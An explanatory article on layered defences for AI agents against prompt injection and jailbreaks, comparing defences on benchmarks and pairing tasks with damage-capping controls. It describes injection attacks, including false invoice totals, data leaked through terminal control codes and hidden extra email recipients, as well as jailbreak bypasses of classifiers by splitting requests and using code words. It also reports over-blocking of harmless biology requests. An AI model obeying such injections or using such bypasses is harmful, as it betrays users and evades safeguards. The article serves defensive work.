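The test is too small to rank CaMeL above PromptArmor on security. One attack in 40 succeeded against CaMeL, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 13%. Three in 40 succeeded against PromptArmor, which is compatible with a rate between about 2% and 20%. The difference in utility is much firmer, since PromptArmor completed 36 tasks and CaMeL 11, but it applies to one model in one environment, and CaMeL's developers report far better results with another planner. The attacks also weren't adapted to any defence. PromptArmor let through 93% of attacks in the search test described earlier, so its three failures here are little guide to how it would perform against a persistent attacker.

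MELON's result is probably due to the neutral task in its second run, which never triggers conditional injections, such as one that applies only when the user asks to pay an invoice.

### Open-ended work

Separation suits most AgentDojo tasks. Only 6 of the 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and all of them require such a change. For example, a bank may refuse a transfer over $500 until the agent fetches a one-time code from the user's inbox. Each task in the benchmark includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, and the average task takes about seven steps, twice as many as in AgentDojo.

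The table gives results with GPT-4o on 560 attack cases, using a standard fixed attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
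| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL fixes its program before the agent learns what the task involves, so it completed no tasks with any of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tried. Its perfect security score is therefore uninformative here. The strictest filters did almost as badly. PIGuard and ProtectAI couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones, so they removed both. PromptGuard 2 did little harm when there was no attack, but when there was one, it discarded the whole tool result, including the information the agent needed.

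DRIFT offered the best compromise of the defences in the table, but it reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Newer models did better with no added defence. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 0.4% to 5% of the standard injections, and 2.1% to 5.6% of the injections that the researchers adapted to the scenarios by hand. Under the adapted attacks, they still completed 49% to 68% of tasks.

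This favours training the model over filtering its input, but Li and colleagues warn that their attacks are weak against recent models, whose training probably included the standard attack. For open-ended tasks, a company currently depends on learned judgement, in the model or in a filter, and has to limit the damage when that judgement is wrong.

### When the right action depends on the email

Suppose the employee tells the assistant to accept an email's invitation if the email is a meeting request. As in the FIDES calendar example, a quarantined model can answer only yes or no, so a hostile email can't add a step. But an attacker can still get a "yes" by sending an ordinary meeting request that contains no injection. Whether to accept depends on the email's content and sender.

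Knowing the sender settles many such cases. Chang and colleagues give the example of an email asking for details of a company's planned share offering, which may be legitimate from a colleague and an attack from anyone else. A correct provenance label separates the two without a filter. The label doesn't help if the system mislabels the source or the colleague is the attacker, and Chang and colleagues argue that a classifier still has to assess the request in those cases. It might detect that the request is unrelated to the user's task.

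A filter can't rely on whether a request looks suspicious, because legitimate requests often do. In one of AgentDyn's legitimate emails, a friend asks the user to buy a light bulb and gives the username and password for the friend's own shopping account. A filter trained to flag emails about passwords would block this request, but a filter lenient enough to allow it would also let through an attacker's version of the same request.

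The fixed limit should therefore ensure that a wrong answer does little harm. If accepting an invitation can only add an event to the employee's own calendar and send a standard reply, the worst result is an unwanted meeting and a sender who knows that the address works. For a to-do list, the company could let the agent draft documents and search files but require approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. An attacker could still waste the agent's time or spoil a draft, but couldn't move money without approval.

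### When the harm is only text

In an example also from Chang and colleagues, an employee asks for a summary of a $500 invoice, and an injection in the invoice tells the assistant to report $50. There is nothing for a runtime monitor to block, because the user asked for a summary and the assistant writes one. Narisetty and colleagues call harmful text a content failure and harmful action an authorisation failure. The out-of-band defences they survey address only authorisation failures.

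A filter can find the instruction to report $50 and delete it before the assistant reads the invoice. It can also check the finished summary against the invoice and flag a total that doesn't match. It can't help if the attacker writes a false total in the invoice, because the summary would match the invoice.

Text can also cause an action after it leaves the model. Chang and colleagues describe an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on an assistant running in the Mac's terminal. When a user asked about one customer in a spreadsheet, an attacker's instruction in one of the cells led the model to put other customers' data inside a control code in its answer. The model called no tool, but the terminal acted on the code and sent the data out in a network request.

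Ordinary code can prevent this by removing control codes from every answer, just as it can block links and images from unapproved sites. It can also reduce the damage from a misleading summary. Software could copy the total from the invoice and display it next to the summary, so the employee would notice the difference. The payment system could take its amounts from purchase orders instead of summaries. Those measures work for figures, but no equivalent exists for a summary that leaves out a contract's worst clause or describes a weak job applicant as outstanding. In those cases, the company depends on the filter, the model and a reader who checks the original.

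### When the authorised user is the attacker

A login or signature can prove that a request came from the user, but this does not help when the user asks for instructions for making a weapon, because the harm is in the answer. Filters are the main defence against this kind of request, known as jailbreaking, after the model's own training.

Anthropic's filters for this purpose are called Constitutional Classifiers. Their training examples come from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

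Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how attackers got past that version. Some split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Others had the model answer in code words, so that a filter reading only the answer found nothing wrong. The new system reads each answer together with the request. A cheap probe of the model's activations checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The two scores are then combined:

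final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% in the original study of the first version. People hired to break it spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the questions, but no attack worked on all eight.

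These results are much better than injection filters have achieved against adaptive attackers, perhaps partly because the task is narrower. Dangerous weapons advice, unlike a fraudulent invoice, has a recognisable subject. But the evidence is limited. The researchers found serious weaknesses at a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, down from 0.019 for the earlier design, but the lower figure rests on a single discovery and the true rate could be as high as 0.028. With great effort and automated tools, experts outside the bounty programme also found attacks on an intermediate version that worked for all the questions.

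Anthropic's Fable 5, released on June 9, needed filters that covered a broader subject. Its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons were deliberately strict. Anthropic said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. Amazon researchers still got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users until July 1.

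Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the restriction as a failure. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replies that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Kovacs reports that when another researcher claimed a bypass, Anthropic answered that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest was public information.

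Anthropic retrained the classifier, which now blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it has the same weakness as a static benchmark. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Developers can reduce false alarms without a new kind of filter. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier cut these blocks by about 85%. The classifier still blocks professional research in fields such as virology, where the same experiment might help develop a vaccine or a weapon.

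No filter can tell from the text alone whether some requests are legitimate. In security testing, Anthropic writes, legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A verifiable control signal can supply that information. Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards removed. It expects to keep blocking high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to people it trusts.

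Fable 5's switch to a weaker model for flagged requests is another fixed limit. An innocent user still gets an answer, and an attacker gets only what the weaker model can provide. The switch doesn't address requests that the classifier misses, but Anthropic looks for some of those afterwards. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Fable 5 assessed each conversation just after responding. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Such a review can expose a campaign of misuse, but only after the model has responded.

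A dishonest employee is easier to stop when the harm comes from an action the assistant takes. If the assistant can pay only accounts in the supplier register, an employee can't get it to pay a private account unless they can also edit the register.

### When people approve without reading

Many of these limits rely on a person to approve the action. Approval protects the company only if the person reads the request, and CaMeL's developers warn that people may stop reading when requests come too often.

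Benchmarks mostly don't measure how often real users approve harmful calls. For example, Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation and left the task unfinished, so they instructed the agents to carry on without asking. Progent's developers had their system approve every new permission automatically.

Some invented numbers show why it matters. Suppose an employee receives 100 requests a day, reads one in ten carefully, and spots 90% of the harmful calls among those. The share of harmful calls that go through is

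1 − (0.1 × 0.9) = 91%

A filter could approve routine calls itself and send only the suspicious ones to the employee. Suppose it sends on 90% of harmful calls and so few harmless ones that the employee now reads eight requests in ten. Harmful calls go through if the filter misses them or the employee does:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 35%

This large improvement is the best argument for using a filter to reduce approvals, but it depends on the filter continuing to catch 90%. If an attacker finds a wording that the filter always misses, every harmful call goes through without the employee having a chance to stop it. The company would then be slightly worse off than with the inattentive employee alone.

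Some calls should therefore go to an employee regardless of the filter's output, such as the first payment to a new account or any payment above a set amount. If these are rare, the employee has more reason to read them. The remaining calls need limits that don't depend on anyone's attention, such as a daily spending cap.

Even a careful reader may lack the information needed to spot an injection. Chang and colleagues point out that an injection can be in a part of a web page that the browser doesn't display, or in an encoding that the model understands and the reader doesn't. The result can also look correct. If a user asks the agent to send a report to a supervisor, an injection might add the attacker as a second recipient, and the supervisor would still receive the report. The approval screen should show every recipient, amount and account number, and ordinary code should copy them from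 the tool call, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading description.

### Tasks, controls and the work left over

The controls in this table cap the damage if the company sets them up correctly and keeps outside text out of the user's request. They don't guarantee that the agent does the task well.

| Task | Control that caps the damage | Job left to filters |
|---|---|---|
| Change an address that the user has typed out | A plan made from the request alone | Almost none |
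| Pay a supplier's invoice | Account from the supplier register, amount matched to a purchase order, approval of the exact payment above a set sum | Flag forged invoices and inflated amounts when no purchase order exists |
| Accept meeting requests | A yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model, with access only to the user's calendar and a standard reply | Recognise unwanted or deceptive invitations |
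| Work through an emailed to-do list | Low-risk tools only, with approval for payments, deletions and outside messages | Spot items that an attacker added, which filters do poorly |
| Shop or fill in forms on unfamiliar websites | A spending cap and no access to unrelated private data | Tell helpful instructions on a page from hostile ones |
| Summarise a document | No tools, no control codes or unapproved links, key figures shown beside the summary | Remove injected instructions and flag summaries that contradict the document |
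| Answer the public's questions about dangerous subjects | Verified access to the riskiest capabilities, and a weaker model for flagged requests | Recognise harmful requests and answers, as the main defence |
| Run a long task with many approvals | A spending cap, and mandatory approval for a few serious actions | Decide which of the other calls a person should check |
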